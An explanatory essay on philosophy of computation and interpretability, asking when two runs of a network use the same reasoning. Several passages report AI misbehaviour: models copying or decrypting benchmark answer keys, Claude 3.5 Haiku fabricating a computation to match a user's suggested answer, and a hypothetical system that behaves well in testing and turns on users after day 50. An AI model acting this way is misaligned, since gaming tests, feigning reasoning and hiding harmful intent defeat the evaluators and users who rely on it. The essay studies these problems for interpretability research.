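# When two runs of a neural network count as the same reasoning

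## What does it mean to ask whether two runs use the same reasoning?

A neural network can reach the same answer for two inputs by the same internal route or by different ones, and the outputs alone may not show which. The question belongs partly to the philosophy of computation, where people have argued since the 1960s about what it takes for a physical system to carry out an algorithm. It is also partly a question for interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks produce their outputs. "Reasoning" here means whatever steps inside the network lead from input to output, and does not imply that the network thinks or understands.

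### Networks, runs and interventions

A neural network takes an input, such as a sentence, as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The last layer's numbers give the output. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The numbers computed along the way, called activations, change with the input. A run is one execution of the network on one input, including all the activations it produces. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token requires a separate run. A hundred-token answer therefore takes a hundred runs, with the input growing by one token each time.

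To say what an output depended on, we need a way to describe what would have happened if something had been different. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal models for this. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. Their example is a circuit with four input bits, A1 to A4. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 if they differ, and B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The output C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal and 0 otherwise. When the input is 0, 0, 1, 0, B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so C is 0.

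An intervention sets a variable by hand and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Suppose we take the value of B2 from a run on another input, 0, 1, 1, 1, where B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C is again 0. Putting that B2 into the original run makes B1 and B2 equal, so C changes from 0 to 1. Borrowing a value from another run is called an interchange intervention, and from its result we can learn something about how the circuit works that we couldn't learn from the two outputs alone.

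A neural network is a causal model too. Its activations are the variables, its weights fix the rules, and an experimenter can overwrite any activation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". The researchers suppressed the activity they had identified with "Texas" and switched on the activity that stood for "California" in a similar prompt about Oakland, and the output changed to "Sacramento". The original answer therefore depended partly on an intermediate step that represented the state. The researchers also found a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a single run can use more than one mechanism.

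### What one might compare

Sometimes people compare two different networks. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks to track whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even, and all 30 reached perfect accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of units whose activations, when copied from a run on another input, would usually make the network give that input's answer. The group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Networks with different group sizes might still follow the same steps. But the paper also describes a clearer case, a pair of networks with different wiring and exactly the same input–output probabilities at a fixed delay. Inputs and outputs at that delay can't distinguish the two networks in any number of trials, but recording one interior unit distinguishes them at odds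 of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

One might instead compare two runs of one network on the same input. In theory the runs are identical, because the weights, input and arithmetic are the same. On real servers, they can differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment that gave a large language model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token to avoid random sampling. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

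The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many requests it is handling. With routines that add in the same order whatever the load, all 1,000 texts came out identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, adds that in models which write out long reasoning, a small early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. Once two texts differ, the next runs have different inputs. Before that point, only some trailing digits differ, and hardly anyone would count that as different reasoning.

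The remaining case, one network run on two different inputs, is the main subject from here on. The weights are the same in both runs, and the question is whether the network processed the two inputs in the same way.

### The leaked answer key

Suppose a language model is given the problem 17 × 24, along with a page of other material that includes a leaked answer key. The input also contains a flag that is either on or off. The model answers 408 in both cases, but it works out the product when the flag is off, and looks up the problem in the key and copies the answer when the flag is on.

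As long as the key is correct, someone who sees only the answers can't tell whether a run worked out the answer or copied it. If we change the key so that it wrongly lists 409, the flag-off run still gives 408 and the flag-on run gives 409. The two runs' outputs depended on different things all along, but the difference showed only when the key changed.

Something close to this happens in real models. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which it computed. They gave it another that required the cosine of 23423, which it cannot compute directly, and told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8 and presented that as the cosine. The crucial digit is an 8 in both cases. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the cosine reasoning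 changed to match it, but the square root did not change.

This evidence has limits. The authors call the example somewhat artificial and say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. They found the copying and the computing, but not what made the model use the hint in one case and not the other, which corresponds to the flag in the answer-key example.

Models sometimes get hold of the answers to a test. The US standards agency NIST cites the evaluation group METR, whose researchers saw models obtain an existing answer that the graders used to check their work. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes a model that recognised the test it was taking and decrypted the key. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) covers milder cases on science benchmarks, such as correct answers reached by guessing or trying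 candidates one by one.

A natural way to detect copying from a hint is to remove the hint. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) classes a piece of reasoning as a shortcut if the answer is right with the hint and wrong without it. This is a sensible test of whether the model needs the hint, but not of whether it used the hint. A model that can multiply, but copies whenever a hint is present, may go back to multiplying when the hint is removed. It would get the answer right both times, and the test would miss the copying. A hint with a wrong answer would reveal it, because a model that was copying would give that wrong answer.

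### Two quick criteria that fail

Two runs of a network can use different reasoning even though the weights are the same in both. The network is one fixed procedure that every run carries out, but if that were enough, all its runs would use the same reasoning by definition, including one that works out an answer and one that copies it, and there would be nothing left to investigate. The model can be described as a single program with two branches, but the person who asked wanted to know which branch ran. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an Alignment Research Center research note on telling normal from abnormal causes of a model's output, expresses a similar hope that two behaviours can involve the same parts of a model and still come from different mechanisms. Between networks, requiring identical weights is too strict, because a change in the eighth decimal place of one weight would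 mean that two networks never count as using the same reasoning.

Requiring the activations to match instead would not work for language models, because runs on different prompts would essentially never qualify. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves this for the activations at the last token of a prompt, which the model uses to predict what comes next. For standard models with randomly chosen starting weights, two different prompts give different last-token activations with probability one, both before and after training.

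For two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-token activations is a real-analytic function of the weights. Real-analyticity is a strong form of smoothness, and it implies that the function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. The function isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random starting weights therefore almost surely give them different activations too. The last step of the argument is to show that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot move the weights into that zero-probability set.

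Someone could still build collisions deliberately, for instance by giving two words the same numerical code, but Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts. They also recovered the exact text of 100 prompts from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an older language model.

The activations uniquely identify the input. If two runs must have equal activations to count as the same reasoning, then runs on 17 × 24 and 31 × 12 count as different reasoning even if the model multiplied in exactly the same way. Because of rounding, even two runs on the same input may count as different.

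Requiring the activations to be only nearly equal is a limited help. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts lay 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last, so there is no single obvious tolerance. A more serious problem is that closeness may reflect how similar the prompts are rather than how similar the procedures are. The flag-on and flag-off versions of 17 × 24 differ in one marker, while two flag-off multiplications can differ in every digit. A tolerance loose enough to group the two multiplications together could well group multiplying with copying. A better criterion requires knowing which differences in the activations matter to the procedure, and that already requires having some procedure in mind.

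### Function, algorithm and physical detail

The two failures correspond to a distinction the neuroscientist David Marr drew in 1982 between three levels of describing a system that processes information: what it computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and its physical realisation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of choosing the option with the highest expected value. A system could calculate every expected value and compare them, or sample a few possible outcomes and average them, and either method could run in neurons or in silicon. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to language models and places weights and units at the level of physical realisation.

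Comparing the functions that two runs compute is too coarse a test of whether they use the same reasoning. Working out an answer and copying it from a correct answer key give the same output for every problem in the key. If the inputs also include incorrect keys, the two methods no longer always agree, so even "the same function" depends on which inputs we consider. Comparing physical detail is too fine a test, since every input produces its own activations. A useful criterion has to compare algorithms, which lie between these two levels of detail.

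An algorithm can be described at different levels of detail. Geiger and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent names a learning algorithm, that Adam is a more specific version of it, and that any implementation of Adam must also specify details such as the learning rate. Descriptions of the multiplying model can vary in the same way. "Gets the product somehow" includes copying, "multiplies the two numbers" excludes it, and "multiplies digit by digit, carrying as it goes" also excludes other ways of multiplying. Two runs can match under one description and differ under a more detailed one, so a claim that they use the same algorithm is incomplete until it gives the level of detail.

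Even two runs that follow the same steps may not count as the same reasoning. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses the Fermat test, a quick check for prime numbers. A number *n* passes if, for a chosen number *a* smaller than *n*, *aⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but a few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, also pass for every choice of *a*. The primes and the Carmichael numbers share the property that for every prime *p* dividing *n*, *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1. For the prime 563 this is trivial, because its only prime divisor is itself. For 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, it holds because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. A computer follows the same instructions for 561 and 563, but the two numbers pass for different reasons. The Center counts these as distinct mechanisms, using "mechanism"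 in a sense closer to "explanation" than to "parts at work", though it admits that "distinct" is hard to define precisely. Someone who asks whether two runs used the same reasoning could be asking about the steps, or about why the steps produced their result.

Tests of an AI system before release cover only some runs, and its users will depend on others. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan that good behaviour in testing is reassuring about later behaviour only if the same kind of reasoning produces both. They discussed a system that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and turns on its users after that. It passes any test that stops at day 40. Requiring equal weights would miss the change on day 50, because the weights stay the same, while requiring equal activations is too strict, because the activations already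 differ by day 2. Xu wants a criterion that flags the first time the date check comes out differently, but not the use of an addition procedure learned in training on larger numbers than the system has met before. Filan raised what Xu called "an extremely valid objection", that on a sufficiently high-level description the system does the same thing every day, which is to wait until it can take over, so nothing changes on day 50.

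## Why can almost any system be said to perform almost any computation?

To compare two runs by their algorithms, we first need to know what makes a run count as carrying out an algorithm. The obvious proposal is that a computer or network implements an algorithm if we can pair its physical states with the algorithm's stages so that the states occur in the same order as the stages. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this proposal is far too permissive, because it implies that every ordinary physical object, including a rock, implements every finite automaton.

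A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule that determines which state follows each one. Some automata also take inputs and produce outputs, but Putnam began with those that do neither. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to have the right functional organisation. If a rock has every such organisation, functionalism implies that the rock has a mind. The same argument also applies to algorithms that have nothing to do with minds.

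### The rock and the wall

Putnam did not spell out the definition of implementation he relied on, but *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) reconstructs it. Roughly, a system implements an automaton over some period if each of its physical states can be assigned an automaton state so that, whenever one physical state causes the next, the automaton's rule leads from the state assigned to the first to the one assigned to the second.

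Take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, going A, B, A, B over four moments. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, works through this case with a rock. The rock's atoms move, and light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. Putnam assumed that it never returns to exactly the same total physical state. On that assumption, we can divide its history into four stretches, r1, r2, r3 and r4, with no state in common.

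After the fact, we group r1 and r3 as state A, and r2 and r4 as state B. The rock then goes A, B, A, B, as required. If we instead count r1 as C, r2 as D, and both r3 and r4 as E, the same four stretches fit an automaton that goes from C to D to E and stays there.

| Moment | Rock | Alternating automaton | Automaton that stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | A | C |
| 2 | r2 | B | D |
| 3 | r3 | A | E |
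| 4 | r4 | B | E |

In general, we list the automaton's successive states beside the rock's successive physical states, then map each automaton state to every physical state listed beside it. The physical states must not repeat, because a repeated one might have to stand for state A at one moment and state B at another. Chalmers grants Putnam this assumption and points out that the result would be striking even if it held only for systems that never repeat themselves.

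One objection is that "r1 or r3" is just a list, not a real state of the rock. This may be right, but the objection needs a criterion for which lists count as real states, because many accepted physical states are also lists of this kind. Sprevak mentions electric charge and thermal energy, which can be the same in many otherwise different arrangements of a rock's particles, and the states of an ordinary PC, which can correspond to signals in various components. Philosophers have proposed several restrictions on which groupings count.

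John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a much less technical argument. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) held that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same formal structure as the program. He didn't identify the pattern, though it would be reasonable to ask him for it. Putnam's recipe shows how to construct one. Searle also thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the result. His deeper claim was that nothing is a symbol until someone treats it as one, which a tighter definition would not change.

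### What a single recorded run leaves open

The argument also applies to neural networks. Suppose the model with the leaked answer key runs with the flag on and copies 408 from the key. We record its activations at four successive layers, and the four records all differ. We can pair them with the steps "read the problem, work out 17 × 4 = 68, work out 17 × 20 = 340, add to get 408" or, equally well, with "read the problem, find its line in the key, read the entry, give 408". Both mappings fit all four records and end in the right output.

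Recording more of the network doesn't help, since it only provides more distinct states to pair with steps. A single run, considered alone, fits any algorithm that ends in the same output and has no more steps than the run has distinct states. For any two runs considered this way, we can choose mappings that make them share an algorithm or mappings that make them differ. Whether a run copied or multiplied must therefore depend partly on what would have happened under other conditions, for instance if the key had listed 409.

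### Transitions that never took place

Chalmers replies to Putnam that a system implements an automaton only if it would make the right transition whenever it was in the relevant state, however it got there. Putnam's rock fails this requirement.

One failure is that even the transitions that did occur, such as the rock's move from r1 to r2, might have gone differently if the light, temperature, gravity or other influences on the rock had been slightly different. Putnam argued that being in state A determined the move to B, but he assumed that the person predicting the move also knew what would act on the rock during the next interval. Chalmers rejects this as illegitimate information, not much better than being told the next state.

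Putnam's mapping also fails to cover transitions that did not occur. Suppose the alternating automaton has two more states, C and D, where C leads to D and D leads to A. The rock's run never visited C, so the mapping doesn't specify which physical state C would be. "Every time the rock was in C, it moved to D" is true only because the rock was never in C. The definition requires that the rock would move to D if it were in C. The rock matches only a trace, the sequence of states the automaton passes through on one run, and an automaton has many possible runs.

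Putnam's general objection to counterfactuals was that they depend on how similar possible worlds are to each other, which is an even vaguer notion than the one we are trying to explain. This objection seems weak against Chalmers, who doesn't need to identify the most similar world. He asks for a regularity that holds in all or nearly all circumstances, as the law of gravity does.

### A clock, a dial and a list of inputs

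Chalmers himself showed that the counterfactual requirement hardly helps for simple automata. Before that, according to Sprevak, most people writing about the problem thought the requirement solved it.

He imagines a system with two extra parts. A clock is any part that reliably passes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it. A dial is any part that can be in one of many states and stays in whichever one it is put. Neither is hard to find, and marks on a rock would do as a dial. With four clock states and two dial settings, we can cover the automaton with the rules A to B, B to A, C to D and D to A:

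| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

Suppose the dial is at 1, so the system alternates between A and B and never reaches C. If it were in C, with the dial at 2 and the clock at 1, it would still move to D, because the clock would tick and the dial would stay put. The same holds for every other entry, as long as the clock doesn't run out. For a larger automaton, we add dial settings until every state has a place. Every system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs, even when implementation requires the right counterfactuals to hold.

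Chalmers concludes from this that such automata are too simple to be worth implementing. Each state has exactly one successor, so the structure is just a few unbranching sequences. Inputs add branches, and a system that goes through the same states whatever its input will not follow them.

But the problem returns if the system also keeps a list of all the inputs it has received, so that every possible sequence of inputs leaves it in a different state. We can then pair each list with the state the automaton would be in after those inputs, which gives the correct transitions for every input. The outputs must also match, which rules out a rock, but any system with a dial and an input list implements every automaton that has the same input–output behaviour as the system.

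Chalmers illustrates the problem with two machines. The first outputs zero whatever it receives. The second receives a number, calculates exhaustively whether it is prime, and then outputs zero in either case. If we give the first machine a dial and a list of its inputs, it counts as implementing the second. Chalmers calls this result "quite counterintuitive" but accepts it. Nothing in the first machine tests for primes, so whoever writes down the mapping has to do that to know which lists to pair with which stages of the calculation.

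Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a language model's last-token activations almost surely identify the whole prompt, so language models come close to having a built-in list of their inputs. If an arbitrary mapping from those activations were enough to show that a model implements a computation, a model that copied its answers would also implement multiplication, as long as the copied answers were right on all the inputs considered. Knowing only what a model would output for each possible input isn't enough to distinguish two methods that always give the same answers.

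### States with separate parts

Chalmers traces the problem to treating each state as a single undivided thing. He proposes instead the combinatorial-state automaton, in which a state is a list of components, each with its own value. A rule determines each component's next value from the current components and inputs. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate part for every component, and the parts must go through the right transitions for every combination of values. He stipulates that separate parts occupy separate regions of space.

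Requiring the right transition from every combination of states makes cheating difficult. Suppose a system has three parts and each keeps its own list of the inputs. In an ordinary run the trick still works, because any one of the lists contains the full history. Now suppose we replace the second part's state with the one it would have had after different inputs, and leave the first and third unchanged. The first part's next state will depend only on its own list and the new input. In almost any interesting automaton it should also depend on the second part's state, so the system makes a wrong transition. An interchange intervention does the same thing to a network, combining the state of one part with the states of others from a different history. Here it reveals a failure that no choice of ordinary inputs would.

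Someone could still get round this with a system in which every part copies the contents of all three parts at each step, but the system would triple in size every time. Chalmers calculates that after 100 steps each part would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, and soon larger than the known universe. He concedes that such a system would satisfy his definition but thinks it shouldn't count, and he suggests also requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition. He leaves open how to make that requirement precise.

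The growth argument is much stronger for long computations than for short ones. With three parts, ten steps multiply the size by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which can still be feasible to store. A single pass through a network can have only a few dozen layers, and its activations can hold a lot of information, so size alone may not rule out false implementations there. A theorem shows that triviality returns for neural networks if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

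### Can unused possibilities matter?

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues against any use of counterfactuals. He starts from a machine described by Alan Turing, a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless a brake holds it. The machine's description includes branches, because what happens next depends on the brake. But if we know that the brake is off throughout, the wheel just repeats the sequence 1, 2, 3, and Putnam's mapping can match that sequence to the states of any open physical system. Bishop claims only that the other system goes through the same trace, not that it implements the whole machine, and he asks why anything more than the trace should matter.

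Bishop imagines a robot that is looking at a red square and experiences it as red because of the program it runs. He then deletes, one by one, the transitions in the program that this input never triggers. The deletions change nothing that happens inside the robot, but by the end it can respond only to the red square and has no more counterfactual structure than the clockwork. If experience required counterfactuals, the robot's experience would have to fade at some point because it had lost something it was not using. Bishop finds this implausible, and concludes that if the original robot has experiences because of its program, so does any open system.

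Bishop reports Chalmers's answer that the robot at the end is no longer sensitive to its input and merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies that a fault in the original robot's camera link could leave it stuck on an image of a red square. It would then be just as insensitive to the outside world, yet its program would run as usual and it would presumably go on having the experience. This reply doesn't seem to settle the matter, because the robot with the faulty camera still has a program that would respond to a different image if one reached it, and the stripped robot does not. Chalmers similarly points out that the brains of people whose senses don't work would still respond to stimulation further in.

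*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying worry as a mismatch between computation, which depends on what could have happened, and consciousness, which presumably depends only on what does happen. Someone who accepts both claims has a reason to doubt that consciousness is computation, but no reason to remove counterfactuals from the definition of computation. They can therefore still use counterfactuals to answer the question about algorithms. For example, a device that shows 9 when given 3 × 3 is not a multiplier unless it would also get other products right. The claim about consciousness is also open to dispute because, according to the paper, an artificial neuron can carry information by staying silent.

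One could still apply Bishop's argument to reasoning and ask how the way a model got 408 in this run could depend on runs that never took place. The relevant possibilities depend on how the network is built now. The weights that would have carried 409 from an altered key to the output are already there during the run that carries 408, and altering the key is a way to find out about them.

Bishop's deletions show that not every possibility matters equally. Suppose we delete the answer-key model's ability to multiply and leave the flag on. The model still copies and would still follow an altered key, so its reasoning in that run seems unchanged. If we also delete its response to every key entry except 408, it will give 408 whatever the key lists, so it is no longer copying, even if no activation in the actual run has changed. Between these two cases, the model follows the key over a narrower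 and narrower range of entries, with no sharp boundary where copying ends.

This also suggests that Chalmers's requirement is stricter than we need for comparing runs. He asks whether a system implements a whole automaton, so deleting the multiplication branch changes whether the system meets his requirement. To explain how the model reached one answer, we need only the counterfactuals about the route it took, over a stated range of alternatives, and can ignore the unused branch.

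### What makes two parts separate?

Sprevak accepts that counterfactuals belong in the definition, but denies that Chalmers has blocked the triviality argument. We can write the three-part state [2, 1, 3] as the single number 2² × 3¹ × 5³, which is 1,500, and recover the parts by factorising it. The same method turns any combinatorial-state automaton into an ordinary automaton with undivided states. Describing states as lists of components therefore does nothing to block the argument unless the components must correspond to independent parts of the physical system. Chalmers agrees, and himself shows that the two kinds of automaton would be equally easy to implement without this condition, so the dispute depends on what "independent" means.

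Requiring each component of the automaton to occupy a separate region of space is a poor test. Separate regions aren't necessary, because radio signals at different frequencies can carry different values through the same place, and Chalmers himself mentions computers that move a stored value around in memory while a program runs. Sprevak argues that they aren't sufficient either. We can mark out as many neighbouring regions in a rock as the automaton has components. Each region is an open physical system, so by Putnam's argument it implements any simple automaton we like. The regions also share borders, and we can map what happens there to inputs and outputs passing between them. Together, the regions appear to go through all the transitions of the combinatorial automaton, so the rock would again count as implementing it.

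Chalmers has a reasonable answer to this, at least for the version that Sprevak gives in detail. The construction matches what the regions actually do, but the definition also requires that if the regions had been in any other combination of states, they would have affected their neighbours as the rule prescribes. Neighbouring pieces of rock do affect each other, but there is no reason to expect them to follow that rule. Sprevak writes that adding the counterfactuals is "not hard", but doesn't show how, and the tripling system suggests that it would be hard for any long computation.

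Sprevak's other criticism seems more damaging. Without an account of independence that fits radio frequencies and moving memory as well as neatly separated regions, we know that the condition excludes rocks but can't say in general what it admits. Sprevak thinks the right account will refer to what the parts represent. *Computation in Context* (2024) instead ties computation to a particular way of labelling a system's states, and argues that some labellings are not arbitrary.

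Chalmers's conditions were never meant to remove a more modest freedom, which is that one system can perform more than one computation. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir describes an electrical gate with two inputs. It emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. The gate computes AND (1 only when both inputs are 1) if we count everything above 5 volts as a 1, and OR (1 when at least one input is 1) if we count everything above 2.5 volts as a 1. Both descriptions hold for all inputs and support counterfactuals, and neither groups voltages in a peculiar way. Shagrir shows that such gates can be combined into large systems that carry out two complex computations at once.

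Chalmers doesn't see cases like this as a problem. A system can implement several automata, he says, and whether it implements any given one is still an objective question. That is a fair reply to the charge that computation depends on the observer, but it leaves a problem for comparing runs. Suppose the gate receives 1 volt on both inputs in one run, and 1 volt and 7 volts in another. On the AND reading, both runs output 0. On the OR reading, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. There is no answer to whether the gate went through the same steps in both runs until someone specifies which voltages count as a 1.

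## Which further criteria keep computation from being trivial?

Shagrir's gate, which computes AND or OR depending on which voltages count as a 1, poses a much smaller problem than Putnam's rock. If Putnam is right, every system implements every computation, which would leave nothing to find out about how a network reached its answer. This problem is called triviality. The gate's problem is indeterminacy, which means that a system implements a few rival computations. The gate implements both AND and OR, but no choice of threshold makes it output 1 only when its inputs differ. Most of the criteria that philosophers have added to Chalmers's account target triviality, and some of them do not reduce indeterminacy.

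### Renaming states and regrouping them

*Computation in Context* describes an even simpler gate with only two voltages. It outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 volts is 1 | If 0 volts is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
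| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The fourth column is the truth table for AND, and the fifth is the truth table for OR. The two readings sort the gate's states into the same two groups and only swap the names. Swapping the names can't affect whether two runs match, because a gate that goes through the same groups in both runs does so whatever we call them.

The gate with three voltage bands is more troublesome because its two readings group the voltages differently, so two runs can match under one reading but not the other. Shagrir describes a second gate that computes AND at either threshold. If we alternate the two kinds in a chain of four, all four gates compute AND at one threshold, while at the other they compute AND, OR, AND, OR.

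Both problems are separate from the claim that everything computes something. Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, argue that a purely counterfactual account has this consequence. On such an account, the solar system computes the laws of motion because the planets would have ended up where those laws require even if they had started in other positions. Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, objects that people ordinarily distinguish laptops from planets. Campbell and Yang accept the consequence and reply that analysing the everyday word is a different project from finding the notion that a theory of mind needs. We can set this dispute aside when comparing runs, because nobody doubts that a neural network computes something.

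### How much do counterfactuals already exclude?

One defence of the counterfactual requirement is that it needs few further criteria, because it already excludes almost every automaton. For example, an automaton with ten states and two possible inputs needs a table of 20 entries, one for each combination of state and input. Each entry can be any of the ten states, so there are 10²⁰ possible tables.

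A physical system that also has ten states and two inputs follows just one pattern of transitions, including those it would make under inputs it never receives. We can assign the automaton's ten state names to the system's states in 10! ways, or about 3.6 million, and each assignment fits only one transition table. If the input names are fixed, the system therefore implements at most about one in 28 trillion of the possible automata, and the ones it implements differ only in the names of their states.

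The counting reply won't satisfy someone who wants every system to have exactly one computation, because a tiny fraction of a huge number can still be large. But I think its more serious weakness is assuming that the system has only ten states. A real object has vastly more, and we choose how to group them. With 20 physical states, there are 10²⁰ ways to assign ten names, as many as there are tables. Most of those assignments would get some transition wrong, but the count no longer guarantees that the system implements only a tiny fraction of the tables. Chalmers's clock, dial and input list add states of this kind. The counting reply is good if something else limits how we may group the states.

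### Grouping only similar states

To keep computation from being trivial, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 that the physical states we group together must be physically similar and that the variables of the computation must correspond to independent parts of the system.

His target was an argument about a bucket of water, which Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* sets out in detail. A vending machine sells Coke for 15 cents and takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins. It needs three internal states: nothing paid, 5 cents paid and 10 cents paid. Suppose we replace its insides with a bucket of water. Each coin that falls in leaves the water in a new state and sends out a unique pattern of ripples. A device at the edge converts each pattern into no output, a Coke, or a Coke with 5 cents change. With a suitable conversion, the bucket would give the right output for any sequence of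 coins over a given period.

We complete the mapping by grouping the states of the water to match the states of the machine. The water after a single 5-cent coin counts as "5 cents paid", and so does the water after a 10-cent coin and two 5-cent coins, because the machine would have sold a Coke and have 5 cents towards the next one. Godfrey-Smith's condition rules out this grouping because the two states of the water need not resemble each other in any relevant way. It also rules out Putnam's lists of unrelated rock states.

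It is hard to decide what counts as similar. A computer can hold the same value as electric charge in its memory and as magnetisation on a disk, so a condition that separated these would be too strict. We can't call them similar just because they play the same role in the computation, since the mapping was supposed to establish that. Matthias Scheutz, whose proposal Shagrir discusses, takes the groupings from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory. This suits engineers, who can choose a theory by its usefulness. There is no equally settled theory of which activations in a trained network belong together.

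Schiller replaces similarity with a test in which two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without changing how the system is organised. He argues that swapped states in the bucket would send out different ripples, and someone would have to readjust the device at the edge. In a real vending machine, two slightly different positions of the same switch are interchangeable.

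In the answer-key example, similarity can't separate the two runs if we look at only one recording of each, because every group then contains a single state, which is trivially similar to itself. The condition starts to matter when we compare more runs. Multiplying 17 × 24 digit by digit begins with 17 × 4 = 68, and multiplying 34 × 52 begins with 34 × 2 = 68. If the flag-off runs use this method, their activations should be alike in some respect at that stage, while two runs that copy the answer need not share anything that corresponds to 68. We have to find that respect before the condition can separate the runs, because similarity between whole layers may only reflect similarity between the prompts.

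### Preferring the simplest mapping

Millhouse's *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019) chooses between interpretations of a physical system by their simplicity, without appealing to similarity. An interpretation consists of two functions. One translates physical states into the states of an abstract machine, and the other translates the machine's inputs into interventions on the physical system. Counterfactuals about the machine must translate into true counterfactuals about the system. Among the interpretations that meet this condition, Millhouse prefers the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

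This counts against Putnam's mapping, which is essentially a long list pairing physical states with stages. It also makes "gerrymandered" a matter of degree. For a network, we could at least estimate that degree from the size of the program we need to read the algorithm's variables off the activations. In general, no procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, and its value depends somewhat on the programming language.

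A more specific objection comes from Chalmers's zero-output machine with its list of inputs, where the mapping has to test for primes itself. This may take an enormous number of steps, but a program that tests for primes is only a few lines long. Kolmogorov complexity measures length and ignores running time, so a mapping can perform nearly all of the computation and still have low complexity. The interpretation on which the machine just outputs zero still ranks higher under the criterion, but by a smaller margin than one might expect. There is also no obvious point at which a mapping becomes too complex to count.

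The same thing happens with the answer key. To interpret the flag-on run as multiplication, we can write a mapping that finds 17 and 24 in the activations, multiplies them and labels the layers with the results. This mapping is longer than one for copying only by a multiplication routine, so simplicity gives just a modest reason to reject it. The counterfactual condition clearly excludes it, because the flag-on run gives the key's answer even when the key is wrong.

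### What the system is for

Piccinini adds a different kind of condition, based on function. According to *Physical Computation*, a British Society for the Philosophy of Science review of his 2015 book, he defines a computing system as a mechanism that has the function of processing vehicles (the things it manipulates, such as digits or continuous quantities) according to rules. Rocks and the solar system don't compute because they have no such function.

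A function also provides a standard for mistakes. According to Shagrir's *Review of Physical Computation*, Piccinini thinks an account of computation must explain miscomputation, as well as sameness and difference between kinds of computation. A calculator that gives 407 for 17 × 24 has made a mistake because its function is to multiply. If it had no function, we could just as well describe it as correctly computing some other operation.

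Piccinini uses the system's surroundings to decide between rival computations. Suppose the gate's output drives an arm that moves only if the voltage is above 2.5 volts. This favours the OR reading. Shagrir answers that in another system the arm might move a little between 2.5 and 5 volts and a lot above 5. We could then count either any movement or only large movements as a 1, so both the OR and AND readings would be possible again. Specifying the movement in physical terms would settle the choice, but then a robot with metal arms could never perform the same computation as a human.

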